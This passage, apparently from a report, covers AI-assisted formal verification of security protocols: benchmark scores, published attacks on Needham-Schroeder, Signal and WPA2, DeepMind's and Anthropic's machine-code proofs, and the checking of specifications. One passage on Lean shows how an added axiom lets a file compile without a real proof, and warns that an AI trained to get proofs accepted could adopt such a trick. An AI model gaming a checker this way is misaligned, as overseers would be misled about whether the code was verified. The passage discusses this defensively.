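| Tamarin exposes the planted flaw | 1.000 | 0.753 | 0.961 |

MASTA's perfect score on planted flaws is less impressive than it looks, because a flaw counts as exposed if Tamarin refutes at least one property that should fail. A badly written model in which that property could never hold would also pass. False alarms count against a system only in the third row, where none reached 0.6.

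The third score also guards against empty proofs like the one with the swapped nonces. A matching proof loses marks if it has fewer steps than the expert's, because a very short proof may mean that the protocol never ran. A score of 0.567 therefore does not mean that 43% of the verdicts were wrong, but it is too low to rely on a proof from such a system without checking the model behind it. An attack is easier to check, because a person can follow its messages one by one and see whether it works on the real protocol.

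The value of MASTA's third agent, the coordinator, is uncertain. On a subset of five protocols, removing it reduced scores on three of the five measures to zero. Yet OpenCode, a general coding agent that ran on the same language model without a coordinator, scored between 0.43 and 0.87 on all five measures in the full test. The zero scores may mainly show that MASTA's other two agents depend on the coordinator.

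The test was also easier than real work in some ways. Xiao and colleagues included only protocols that Tamarin can verify by itself within ten minutes, and the published Tamarin files may have been in the language models' training data. MASTA took an average of 21 minutes per task, so a company could run it on every draft of a protocol.

Both benchmarks measure whether AI can translate a given protocol design into a formal model for a prover, and an expert's version exists for comparison. Neither tests whether a language model can invent a protocol. A newly invented protocol would have no expert version to compare against, and if one AI system wrote both the protocol and its formal model, a mistaken assumption could easily appear in both.

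### Attacks outside the model

A proof can also fail to protect users when experts wrote the model carefully, because every model leaves something out. Meadows found another attack on the Needham-Schroeder protocol by dropping the assumption that participants can tell a name from a nonce. Ivan, posing as Alice, starts a session with Bob and intercepts his reply, which contains two nonces. He sends the reply to Alice as the first message of a new session, where she expects a nonce and a name. Alice takes Bob's nonce, Nb, for a stranger's name and sends the key server an unencrypted request for that stranger's public key. Ivan reads Nb from the request and can then finish the session with Bob. Proper message formatting prevents this attack, but a model that assumes proper formatting cannot show that it is needed.

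The symbolic model also assumes that the cryptography is secure. Lowe excluded attacks that exploit the encryption method when he conjectured that his repaired protocol was safe. Backes, Pfitzmann and Waidner (2008), in *Justifying a Dolev-Yao Model under Active Attacks*, later proved the repaired protocol secure with real cryptographic operations in place of ideal ones. Such a proof still depends on the strength of those operations, so a newly discovered weakness in one of them, of the kind AI systems have begun to find, could undermine it.

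Even a long series of proofs about a protocol can miss attacks, as happened with the Double Ratchet. Signal, WhatsApp and Facebook Messenger use this protocol to give every message its own key. It is meant to provide forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals a phone's current keys cannot read past messages. The phone calculates each new key from the previous one with a function that is impractical to reverse, then deletes the old key. Researchers had published proofs about the protocol for years, on paper and by computer, before *Automated formal analysis of Signal's Double Ratchet* (Cheval, Jacomme and Richards, 2026) modelled all of its features in ProVerif and found three attacks that weakened or broke forward secrecy.

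The first attack was on the written specification. Slightly simplified, a phone that receives a message does this:

```
if header.key != stored_key:
    make_new_keys(header.key)
message_key = derive(chain_key)
```

At the start of a session, the receiver's stored key and chain key are both set to None, meaning they are empty. An honest sender's first message includes a real key, which differs from the stored one, so the receiver makes new keys. But if an attacker sends None, it matches the stored key, and the receiver skips that step and derives the message key from None. Anyone can derive the same key, so the attacker can forge the first message.

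ProVerif found this attack automatically. Cheval and colleagues found no app with the fault, because apps normally run a key exchange first, which leaves a different starting state. They say earlier analyses missed the attack by covering the protocol only in combination with a key exchange. Signal corrected the specification in November 2025.

The other two attacks worked on Signal's actual code. In one, the attacker combines the opening of a new session with an encrypted message from an existing one. The receiving phone prepares a temporary record for the new session, including a copy of a private key that many sessions share. It fails to decrypt the message with the new session, then tries its other sessions and succeeds with one of them. It then saves everything, including the temporary record, so it keeps the private key after it should have deleted it.

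In the other attack, the attacker copies an opening message and replaces its public key with another value that produces the same shared secret. The phone would reject an exact duplicate but accepts the altered copy, so it ends up with two sessions that have the same secret. Someone who later steals the second session's keys can decrypt most of the first messages that the phone received in the original session.

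Both attacks require the attacker to obtain keys from the phone later, and they affect only sessions that lack an optional one-time key. The attack that uses the surviving private key also requires breaking Kyber, a newer encryption method that Signal uses as a second layer of protection. Signal's developers fixed each fault within about a week of the report.

ProVerif led the researchers to these two attacks only indirectly. They had not modelled Sesame, the part of Signal that manages several sessions at once. When they tried to join their model to the key exchange, ProVerif reported attacks on the simplified combination, so they searched the code by hand for similar attacks. Earlier computer-aided proofs had left out more. One covered at most three steps in which the two sides exchange new keys, and messages could not arrive out of order in any of the proofs that Cheval and colleagues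 compare with their own.

The new proofs took ProVerif experts several person-months, because the tool could not complete them without guidance. MASTA's tests exclude protocols that need this kind of help. The most complete proof covers the Double Ratchet alone, the one that includes the key exchange covers only a single session, and none covers Sesame yet. The proofs also don't establish that the compiled app does what the model describes.

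WPA2, a security standard for Wi-Fi, had a similar gap. Researchers had proved that its handshake, in which a device and an access point agree on a key, keeps that key secret. In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published the key-reinstallation attack. The attacker makes the access point resend a handshake message, and the device responds by installing the same key again. This resets a counter that should never repeat under one key, so the device encrypts new packets in the same way as old ones, and the attacker can decrypt some of them. The attack does not reveal the key, so it is consistent with the proof, which did not cover when or how often a device installs the key.

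## Does the running code do what the proved protocol says?

A phone runs machine instructions, which a compiler produces from source code that programmers or a language model wrote from the protocol design. Either translation can introduce a fault without invalidating any proof about the design. Proofs that extend to the machine instructions used to take experts years, even for small programs. In the autumn of 2026, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each published such proofs written by AI. DeepMind's proofs cover the core of the Signal messaging protocol, and Anthropic's cover a simpler property of 123 software libraries (collections of code that other programs reuse).

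### Two translations

Many protocols number their messages and use the number in the encryption. As in WPA2, a number must never repeat under the same key. In a design, the counter is a whole number that starts at 0 and grows by 1 with each message, so it never repeats. A programmer will probably store it in a fixed amount of memory, such as 32 bits, which can hold only about 4.3 billion different numbers. After that many messages, the counter returns to 0 and the program starts to repeat numbers, even though the proof about the design is still valid. A tester who sends a million messages will not see the problem.

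The compiler can introduce a security flaw even if the source code is right. Forward secrecy requires a phone to delete old keys, so a programmer adds a line that overwrites the old key with zeros. To make programs faster, compilers often remove writes to memory that the program never reads again, and they may remove this line too. A reviewer who reads the source sees the key deleted, but it may still be in memory when the compiled program runs.

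Compilers also have ordinary bugs. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that researchers using a language model found a previously unknown bug in the compiler for Rust, the language Signal's core library is written in.

### How a refinement proof works

A refinement proof shows that everything a program can do is something its design permits. For the message counter, it has three parts:

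1. Define when a state of the program matches a state of the design. Here, they match if the number m in the program's memory equals the design's counter n.
2. Show that the two match at the start. Both are 0.
3. Show that if they match before the program sends a message, the design permits a step after which they match again.

If all three hold, the program and the design stay matched for any number of messages. Here the third part fails. While m is below 4,294,967,295, both counters go up by 1 and still match. At 4,294,967,295, the program's counter returns to 0 but the design's goes up to 4,294,967,296. The failed step shows the exact state in which the program departs from the design. If the programmer makes the program stop at the last number and require a new key, and the design permits stopping, the proof succeeds.

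A second proof of the same kind can link the source code to the machine instructions. Let B(x) be the set of all possible behaviours of x. The two proofs together establish that

```
B(machine code)  ⊆  B(source code)  ⊆  B(design)
```

where ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second. If no behaviour of the design repeats a number, then no behaviour of the machine code does either.

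This argument works for faults that show up in a single run, such as a repeated number, but it is not enough for secrecy. Suppose the design lets a program fill the unused space in a message with any byte. A program that fills it with a byte of the secret key follows the design but leaks part of the key. A proof of secrecy therefore also has to show that what the attacker sees does not depend on the secret in any way the attacker could use. A program can also leak information about the key by taking longer with some keys than with others, and a proof cannot rule this out if its mathematical description of the machine has no clock.

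There are two ways to guard against compiler mistakes. One is to prove the compiler correct once, for every program it may translate. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) names CompCert, a C compiler, as one of the first major successes of this approach. The other is to prove the machine code correct directly, so that the proof doesn't depend on the compiler being correct. DeepMind and Anthropic both took the second approach.

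Such proofs used to take an enormous amount of work. The best-known example is the proof of seL4, a kernel (the innermost part of an operating system). *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the effort at 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C. That is 23 lines of proof and about half a working day per line of code.

### Why an untrusted AI may write the proof

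Most of that effort went into writing proofs, which language models can now do. The models make mistakes that can look convincing. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this hardly matters for proofs, because a proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again.

A proof checker is a program that reads a proof in a formal language and tests whether each step follows from the previous ones by a fixed set of rules. It treats every proof alike, whoever wrote it. Here is a complete theorem in Lean, the language that Amazon used for Cedar:

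```
theorem room_left (n : Nat) (h : n < 100) : n + 1 ≤ 100 := h
```

The part before `:=` is the claim that if a whole number n is below 100, then n + 1 is at most 100. The part after it is the proof, which is just the assumption h, because Lean defines "n is below 100" to mean "n + 1 is at most 100". Changing the last 100 to 99 makes the claim false, and the checker rejects the proof. A proof about a real program may have millions of lines, but the checker handles each line in the same mechanical way.

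The checker could also have bugs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that in Lean, a small piece of code called the kernel makes the final check of each proof. Lean has had bugs, but programmers have written versions of its kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. In November 2026, Lean's developers used the checker to confirm a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that was about 17 million lines long, too long for anyone to read.

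It is easier to cheat in the file around the proof. Lean lets users add axioms, which are statements that the kernel accepts without proof. It would therefore accept this:

```
axiom shortcut : protocol_is_secure
theorem result : protocol_is_secure := shortcut
```

*AXLE* (2026), which describes an online service for checking Lean proofs, warns that a file can compile without proving the intended statement. The service's verification tool rejects any proof that relies on an axiom other than three standard ones, so it would reject the example above. To save time, the tool does not recheck everything the file has loaded, and a file that used Lean's more advanced features to insert unchecked statements could pass. *AXLE* describes this as rarely an issue for typical AI-written proofs, and names slower tools that check more strictly. A stricter check seems worth the extra time for a security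 claim, because an AI trained to get its proofs accepted could find such a trick by chance and keep using it.

Even a perfect checker shows only that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. The trusted base is everything a proof relies on without checking, including the specification, the description of the machine, the checker and any cryptographic assumptions. An AI can safely write the rest of the proof, but people need a reason other than the proof to believe the trusted base.

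### Signal, down to the machine instructions

DeepMind announced its proofs about Signal on 10 November 2026. Its system, AlphaProof Code, is a group of AI agents that run mainly on Gemini 4 Carbon, one of Google's language models. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* and ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) describe the work, which went roughly as follows:

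1. Agents described in Lean how the processor's instructions, registers and memory behave, and how Linux runs a program.
2. Researchers and AI models together turned Signal's security goals into formal specifications, and human experts reviewed every one.
3. Agents wrote about 1.2 million lines of Lean to check the reasoning behind the protocol.
4. Agents wrote another 5.3 million lines to prove that the compiled program behaves as specified.
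5. Agents audited the result and marked about 1% of it for a person to examine.

The fourth step took more than four times as many lines as the third, which gives some idea of how much a proof about the design leaves out. (The summary on DeepMind's own announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* by Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), gives a lower total of "over three million lines".)

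The whole process took four weeks. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* reports that DeepMind has not disclosed the cost, and that Signal's earlier work on verifying parts of its code made the analysis faster. A protocol that nobody has studied before could therefore take longer than four weeks.

The proofs cover two parts of Signal, PQXDH and the Triple Ratchet. Two phones use PQXDH to first agree on a secret, even if one is offline. The Triple Ratchet, which adds protection against quantum computers to the Double Ratchet, then changes the keys as the conversation goes on. The proved properties are secrecy, authentication, and the protection of messages sent before and after someone temporarily breaks into a phone.

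Libnanews' *Signal* gives the size of the trusted base as about 26,000 lines of specification and machine description. That is one line for every 250 lines of proof, a great saving for a reviewer. It is also about three times the length of seL4's entire C code, so reading it closely is a serious job. A mistake could matter in any of these places:

| Part of the trusted base | What a mistake could mean |
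|---|---|
| specification of Signal's security | the proof omits a protection that users expect |
| description of the processor and Linux | real instructions behave differently from the proved ones |
| assumptions about low-level cryptography | the encryption code has a bug, or its mathematics a weakness |
| Lean's checker | a step in the proof is invalid |

For the third row, the researchers assumed that the basic cryptographic operations were correct instead of proving it. They replaced each operation with a contract, a statement of what it does, and the rest of the proof relies on these contracts. For instance, a contract might state that decrypting an encrypted message with the right key returns the original. If the real code for that operation had a bug, the proof would still be valid, but users' messages might not be safe.

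To test their specifications, the researchers put two previously fixed bugs back into an isolated copy of Signal's code. In both cases, AlphaProof Code produced a machine-checked proof that the altered program was insecure. Such a proof is much stronger evidence of insecurity than a failed attempt to prove the program secure, because an attempt can fail for many reasons, including a lack of skill. The results also show that the specifications are strict enough to exclude at least these two real bugs. However, the researchers tested only two bugs and knew about both beforehand.

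The agents found no new flaws in the parts of Signal they examined. Most of the human work was elsewhere. Tom's Hardware quotes the researchers' main lesson as "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove".

### The parts of Signal without a proof

EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that the proofs of Signal's properties are about a harness, a small program built for the study around Signal's library, libsignal. The harness handles one-to-one sessions and messages, so the proofs don't cover group chats or the rest of the library. ETV Bharat quotes Kohli and Chaudhuri as having proved the properties "down to the exact code running on devices", which is too broad.

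The researchers compiled this program for Linux on AArch64, the 64-bit Arm processor design. Most phones also use these processors, but an Android or iPhone app is a different build, with different instructions around the program's code. The proof makes it more likely that the same source code is correct in the app, but it does not apply directly to the app's machine code.

The app also does much outside the protocol, such as displaying and storing messages. Tom's Hardware points out that if someone added code to the app that copied every message, this sort of proof would probably not detect it.

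Some limits come from the threat model. The ratchet can restore security after a break-in only if the intruder loses access to the phone, because an intruder who still has access can read new keys as the phone creates them. According to Libnanews, PQXDH is designed to keep messages secret from an attacker with a quantum computer, but its mutual authentication still depends on a classical assumption, which such a computer might break. A valid proof of authentication could therefore stop protecting users once these computers exist.

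### From fuzz tests to theorems

AlphaProof Code needed experts to write down what Signal must guarantee. Anthropic and Theorem, a program verification company, avoided most of that work by starting from tests that programmers had already written. They describe the project in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026).

A fuzz test feeds a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watches for crashes. Each test has an entry point, a short piece of code that takes a string of bytes and passes it to the library. The libraries in the study came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for running such tests on open-source software. Claude, Anthropic's model, turned each test into a theorem by replacing the inputs that the test happened to try with all inputs up to a set size:

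```
fuzz test:  for each input tried, the program exits normally
theorem:    for every input under 64 MB, the program exits normally
```

There are more than 2 to the power of 500 million possible inputs under 64 MB, so testing could never cover them all. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) defines a normal exit as one without a crash, a failed assertion (a check the programmer wrote into the code) or a memory-safety error. Memory-safety errors, such as writing past the end of the space reserved for some data, matter most for security because attackers can often use them to take control of a program.

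Claude proved the theorems for the compiled machine code of 239 entry points in 123 libraries, and Rocq, a checker similar to Lean, accepted the proofs. According to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026), they total 180 million lines, or roughly 750,000 per entry point.

The attempts also revealed bugs that years of fuzzing had missed. A simplified example shows how a proof attempt can do this. A program that unpacks compressed data might keep count of the space it has left:

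```
remaining = remaining - length
```

If 3 bytes remain and the next piece has 5, subtracting should give −2. But many programs store such counts in a form that can't be negative, so a 32-bit counter wraps around to 4,294,967,294. The program then acts as if it had 4 GB of free space and writes past the end of its memory. To prove that every write stays inside, Claude would have to show that `length` is never greater than `remaining`. If nothing in the code ensures this, the proof fails at that line, and the unproved case describes the kind of input that triggers the bug.

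One of the real bugs was of this type, according to РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Ukrainian news report. Others included a flaw in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files, and an out-of-range read that occurred only after a particular sequence of file operations. Another, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 MB of data and more than 2 GB of memory. Fuzzers mostly use small inputs because they can try more of them, which may explain why nobody had found this bug.

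That last bug needs 64 MB of input, and the proofs would not rule out another that might need 65 MB. The proofs also cover only single-threaded programs (ones that do one thing at a time) with all their code in one file. The machine code is for RISC-V, a processor design much less common in phones and servers than Arm or Intel's, and the Linux system around it is a mathematical model. When Claude found a bug, it fixed the program and proved the fixed version, so anyone still running the old version has no guarantee.

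Never crashing is a weak property, and Anthropic's choice of fuzz tests made a weak property almost unavoidable. An unpacking program that returned an empty file for every input would never crash, and neither would a messaging library that accepted every forged message. The two projects therefore complement each other more than they compete.

| | DeepMind | Anthropic and Theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Code | one test program built from Signal's library | 239 entry points in 123 libraries |
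| Property | secrecy, authentication, protection before and after a break-in | no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion |
| Source of the specification | experts and AI models | existing fuzz tests |
| Processor | AArch64 | RISC-V |
| Checker | Lean | Rocq |
| Lines of proof | about 6.5 million | about 180 million |

The second approach is easier to adopt for a company that wants assurance about AI-written software, because it requires only an existing test. It would also remove a large class of dangerous errors. But it isn't enough for a new security protocol, since most of the attacks on Signal, WPA2 and the Needham-Schroeder protocol described earlier didn't require a crash.

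### Proofs about the source code

Another project, Signal Shot, aims to verify the Signal protocol and its Rust implementation in Lean. Lean FRO (2026), which develops Lean, describes it as a joint public effort with Signal and the Beneficial AI Foundation. The project uses Aeneas to translate Rust programs into Lean, where people or AI systems can prove theorems about them.

Unlike DeepMind's route, this one needs no description of each processor instruction, but it relies on Aeneas to translate the program faithfully and on the Rust compiler to compile it correctly. A bug like the one Anthropic's researchers found in the Rust compiler could break the compiled program without affecting the proof.

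In return, proofs about source code are easier to keep up to date. A new compiler version can rearrange an unchanged program's instructions, and a proof about the old machine code then no longer applies as it stands. A proof about source code is affected only by the programmers' own changes. Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* describes proofs that run automatically whenever a Signal engineer changes the code for SPQR, the post-quantum part of the Triple Ratchet. If a change breaks an expected invariant and might, for example, cause a crash, the engineer gets an error. These earlier proofs covered only the core of the SPQR code.

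There is little good data on how much time AI saves in such work. Lean FRO gives one case, the verification of a borrow checker for the programming language Move (a borrow checker is the part of a compiler that enforces rules about which code may use or change a piece of data). It took 27 working days with AI, against an estimated five to six months without. That would be a reduction of about three quarters, but nobody did the work without AI to check the estimate. The project was also very different from DeepMind's, because a person worked alongside the AI for over a month, while DeepMind's agents produced millions of lines in about the same time.

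### Where verified programs still fail

CompCert, a partly verified C compiler, offers the clearest evidence of what verification does and doesn't prevent. In 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah tested C compilers with Csmith, a program that generates random C code. Every compiler they tested, including CompCert, sometimes produced wrong machine code without any warning. CompCert's wrong code came from its front end, the part that first reads the C program, which its developers had not proved correct. After the developers fixed it, Csmith found no more wrong code in about six years of processor time.

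Csmith also exposed a fault in CompCert's trusted base. For programs that needed a lot of memory, the compiler produced instructions containing a number too large for the 16 bits the processor provides. The proof had not ruled this out because its description of the processor omitted the limit. Luckily, the next tool in the chain rejected the instructions, so the result was an error message rather than a faulty program. DeepMind's proofs also rely on a description of the processor, so a similar omission there could have a similar effect.

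In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues at the University of Washington examined three formally verified distributed systems (programs that run on several machines at once). They found 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers or return wrong results. The bugs were in the specifications, the verification tools, and the unproved code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk, not in the proved protocols. In one system, the tool that ran the checks could report success when the solver had crashed.

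These findings suggest looking for faults in AI-verified software at the edges of the proved part, where unproved code supplies the data or carries out the decisions. An attacker has little to gain from the proved part and will target those edges instead. Programmers tend to pay them less attention, especially if they describe the whole product as "verified".

Proofs of individual components can leave the connections between those components unverified. The Ethereum Foundation reviewed the Lean proofs for SP1 Hypercube, software that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. SP1 divides the work among components called chips, and the proofs treat each chip separately. They assume that the "bus", which ties the statements about different chips together, is correct, that memory stays consistent, and that certain lookup tables are right. An error in any of these could let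 false evidence through even if every chip satisfied its theorem. SP1's developers had listed these assumptions in the last section of their announcement, but a reader who saw only that the chips were verified could easily miss them.

FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic built with outside researchers, produces cryptographic evidence that a particular language model wrote a particular reply. It comes with two programs for checking that evidence. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), one is written in Lean and proved to accept only what the security theorem covers. It is slow, so the other, written in C++, is for daily use. The two agreed on every piece of evidence in the tests, but no theorem covers the C++ version.

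Amazon's Cedar has the same arrangement, and comparing its two versions exposed bugs. Someone attacking FlashProve would look for false evidence that the C++ program accepts and the Lean program rejects. Users with a lot at stake could run both programs, but they would still depend on the Lean theorem matching what the published paper describes. FlashProve's developers do not promise that it does, and they recommend that someone compare the theorem with the paper by hand.

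## Who checks that the specification is right?

A proof shows that a system meets its specification. If the specification omits a requirement or states one incorrectly, the proof can be valid but prove too little. Proof checkers don't catch these errors because they take the specification as given. Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User Intent Formalization*, explains that no algorithm can ensure that a specification matches what the user wants, because users express their intent in ordinary language and the specification is formal.

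### Valid proofs of too little

Suppose a company wants a server to be reachable only from its support office, at 203.0.113.0/24. An incomplete specification might require only that nobody outside the office can connect on port 22. An engineer could prove that the configuration meets this specification even while the server's database, on port 5432, is open to the whole internet.

A specification meant to permit 203.0.113.0/24 might have two digits swapped and permit 203.0.131.0/24 instead. If the same language model wrote both the specification and the firewall rule and made the same mistake in each, the proof that the rule meets the specification will succeed, and 256 addresses belonging to strangers will be able to connect.

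A vacuous specification rules out nothing. For example, an engineer might write that any connection on a port up to 80 *and* above 1024 must come from the office, when they meant "or". No port is in both ranges, so no connection meets the condition, and every possible firewall satisfies the specification, including one that admits every connection.

Language models make this kind of mistake too. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a case from *FaithformBench* (2026), a test of systems that translate mathematics into formal language. The input was a deliberately false step, which said that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the correct value is 9 × 5 = 45). A translation model called Kimina declared x to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the assumption can never be met, and the false step becomes provable.

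Changing the word order of a specification can also make it trivial. "Someone in this room is at least as tall as everyone" describes the tallest person. "For everyone in this room, someone is at least as tall" is true of any room, because each person is as tall as themselves. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) shows the same swap in a formal theorem about maximum values. It warns that this type of error is the most likely in practice, because the altered statement can still be proved.

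### When a request has two meanings

An ambiguous request can make a specification wrong before anyone writes a formula. Suppose a firewall has a rule that blocks all traffic from a contractor's network, and a manager asks for a new rule that lets anyone reach the web server. Traffic from the contractor to the web server matches both rules, and the firewall applies whichever comes first. The contractor can therefore reach the server only if the new rule is placed above the old one. Even a better language model could not determine the right order, because neither the request nor the existing rules show whether "anyone" includes the contractor.

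In *Tackling Ambiguity in User Intent for LLM-based Network Configuration Synthesis*, Mondal, Bjørner and colleagues (2025) measured how common such conflicts are. They examined 237 distinct lists of access rules from a large cloud provider's network. In 69 of them, at least two rules would treat the same packet differently, and 48 lists had more than 20 such pairs. One list, for traffic entering from outside, had over 100. On a university network, 37.7% of 11,088 lists had conflicts. Some of these were probably deliberate, such as a narrow permission followed by a general ban. Excluding pairs in which one rule applies to only part of the traffic the other covers, the share was 18.6%.

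Their prototype, Clarify, adds one rule at a time:

1. GPT-4 writes the new rule by itself, along with a short structured summary that the user checks. Batfish then verifies that the rule matches the summary.
2. Batfish compares the possible positions for the rule and finds a packet, or a route, that they would treat differently.
3. Clarify shows the operator this example with both outcomes and asks which is right.

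In the example above, the question would be whether to allow a packet from the contractor to the web server. The operator can answer without thinking about the order of the rules. If the new rule overlaps with many others, the method starts with the middle one, and each answer eliminates half of the remaining positions. Placing a rule that overlaps with 100 others would take about seven questions.

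The prototype is more limited than the method, because it can only put a rule at the top or bottom of a list. The researchers tried it on a small invented network, where it asked 17 questions while building 14 routing policies, but they have not tested it with real operators. The method also assumes that some position for the new rule gives the operator what they want. For example, if the contractor should reach the web server only on weekdays, neither answer is right.

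### Specifications written by AI

If code already exists, a tool can infer a specification from it. *Agentic Model Checking* (2026) lists methods older than language models, such as Daikon, which finds conditions that held whenever the code ran. But a specification inferred this way describes what the code does, which is not always what it should do.

*CODE-AUGUR* (Luo, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by trying to break the inferred conditions. An AI agent looks for security flaws in a program. When it judges code to be safe, it writes the assumption behind that judgement into the code as an invariant. A fuzzer then searches for an input that violates the invariant. If it finds one, either the code has a flaw or the agent's assumption was wrong, and a language model decides which.

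One of their cases is gpsd, a program that reads data from satellite navigation receivers. It had room for 184 satellites, and the agent recorded the invariant that the number of visible satellites never exceeds this. But more than ten parts of the program copied the number directly from incoming data, so a malicious packet could set it to 256 and make the program read past the end of its storage. Four months after the first repair, the developers raised the limit because one type of receiver can legitimately report up to 230 satellites. The inferred invariant had exposed a real flaw even though its limit was too low.

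Using Claude Sonnet 4.6, the system found 117 flaws on two benchmarks, 45 of them from broken invariants. The invariants that the fuzzer did not break are still unproven, since it may have missed an input that breaks them.

Writing a specification from a request alone is harder. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) tested this on 581 programming-contest problems. In their introductory example, a program must find the first position of a number in a sorted list. A specification that accepts any position where the number occurs is too weak, and one that forbids repeated numbers in the list is too strong. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a specification that passed all the tests for 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3 Codex for 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 for 51.1%. Newer models have since overtaken these three. GPT-5.3 Codex also wrote correct programs for 153 of 187 problems that it had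 specified wrongly, so it could often solve a problem without being able to state formally what counts as a solution.

*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured whether AI-written specifications are complete as well as consistent with the code. Five mostly older models wrote contracts for 762 small programs, setting out what a function requires of its inputs and what it guarantees about its result. A verifier accepted 7,081 of the results, meaning that the program met its contract. The researchers then tried to prove how each contract related to a reference contract. They proved that 69.4% guaranteed at least as much as the reference and that 46.8% were equivalent to it. The true shares may be higher, because a failed proof does not establish that two contracts differ. The researchers also selected 61 of the reference contracts for review and marked 36 as possibly defective.

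A model that reads a faulty program may copy the fault into the specification. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave three models 903 faulty programs, each with a description of what it was supposed to do, without telling the models that the code was faulty. A specification faithful to the description would make verification fail. Each model, including GPT-5.5, produced such a specification for only about a quarter of the programs.

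That figure probably understates what the models can do, because the researchers turned off their reasoning modes and could not classify 303 of GPT-5.5's specifications. The most dangerous outcome, a specification that lets the faulty program pass, was much rarer, with 33 cases for GPT-5.5. In 27 of these, the specification seemed to describe the faulty behaviour as correct, and in the other six it was too weak. Having the models work out the requirements before considering the code barely helped. The number of faithful specifications from the three models rose from 676 to 680, out of 2,709.

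### Ways to check a specification

The most direct check is for a person to read the specification. Someone who knows the office's real address range can spot the swapped digits, which no solver could detect as a mistake. Review works best on short texts, such as Clarify's summary of a single rule, and is much harder with the 26,000 lines behind DeepMind's proofs about Signal. People can also overlook a misplaced "and" or words in the wrong order, because the wrong version looks much like the right one. Help Net Security reports that FlashProve includes an interactive visualizer to help people go through its formal statements.

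AI reviewers miss errors too. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.3 Codex judged its own specifications and approved 49 of the 191 faulty ones.

Another approach is to restate the specification in plain words. Mirchev, Costea and Singh (2024) proposed translating a formal description of the user's intent back into ordinary language for the developer to inspect. The newsletter *New open tool* presents Claimcheck, which uses a language model to translate a formal claim into English and then compares the translation with the original request. Hiding the request from the model is important because the model could otherwise repeat it instead of translating the claim. This method should reveal a missing condition or a claim about the wrong thing.

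Its main weakness is that models tend to correct errors in what they translate. All the specially trained translators in *FaithformBench* often corrected false statements silently, while general-purpose models did so much less. *LeanSide* (2026) found a similar pattern in a system that translates students' proofs into Lean and back into words. Experts judged the system unfaithful on 2% of correct steps and 18% of incorrect ones. In 12 cases, the student's small error prevented the Lean statement from compiling, so the system fixed the error. Claimcheck relies on translation from formal language into words, which seems more reliable. Translation in that direction contributed to only four of the 40 unfaithful cases.

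Examples let people judge a specification without reading formulas. A good example for the incomplete firewall specification would be a stranger's connection to port 5432, which the specification allows but the company would not. A useful set of examples includes both cases the specification should allow and cases it should forbid. GPT-5.3 Codex scored 58% in Agarwal and colleagues' test, but would have scored 77% if the test had included only allowed cases. Many of the forbidden cases came from contestants who had tried to break each other's programs.

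Even a good set of examples misses some faulty specifications. Wang, Jiang and colleagues made 415 altered versions of correct contracts, each guaranteeing less than the original, and their examples exposed 334 of them. Only 63.2% of the AI-written contracts that passed every example were provably equivalent to the reference.

A solver can test for vacuous specifications without knowing what the user wants. It searches for an input that meets the assumptions and for an outcome that would violate the conclusion. If either search finds nothing, the specification is vacuous. This test would catch the rule about ports up to 80 and above 1024. It takes little effort, but it finds only the extreme case. It flagged 104 of the 7,081 accepted contracts in *VerusEval*, so most of the faults there were of other kinds. It can also miss an assumption that is logically possible but never holds in the system,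 as in the protocol model where Bob can never finish a session. MASTA's check that an honest session can still run would catch that.

Finally, engineers can plant faults in the program and see whether the proof fails, a method called mutation testing. *MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) describes a program that returns the elements two lists share. Its specification requires every element of the result to be in both lists. If someone deletes the step that adds elements, the program always returns an empty list, but the proof still succeeds. The specification also needs to require that every shared element appears in the result.

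Their tool makes such changes automatically. In a study of 794 programs, the researchers examined 284 changes that verification had not detected and found five weak specifications. The work is difficult partly because some changes have no effect on what a program does, and a person has to separate these from the real gaps. DeepMind's test with two old Signal bugs applied the same method on a small scale, using real faults instead of artificial ones. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) cites interviews with 30 practitioners, of whom seven said they used mutation testing to check that a property is real and eight said they inspected examples.

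Mutation testing does little to reveal a mistaken specification. If the firewall and its specification both contain an address with the same digits swapped, the proof will still fail whenever someone plants a fault that admits other addresses, so the specification will appear to work.

*When Verification Is Not Agreement* (Maji, 2026) demonstrates the problem using entry criteria for clinical trials. One model turned the criteria into a specification, and another wrote a program to satisfy it. When both started from the same list of extracted facts, verification succeeded at the first attempt for 50 of 52 documents, and the proofs exposed every planted fault. When each model read the original text instead, they agreed on only 59.3% of the documents, even though both were copies of GPT-4.1 mini. Some of this disagreement was to be expected, because one copy was told to read literally and the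 other to infer the intended meaning. A reviewer can still find passages to check by comparing two specifications written independently from the same request, but the comparison will not reveal a misreading that both models share.

### The dispute over AI-written proofs

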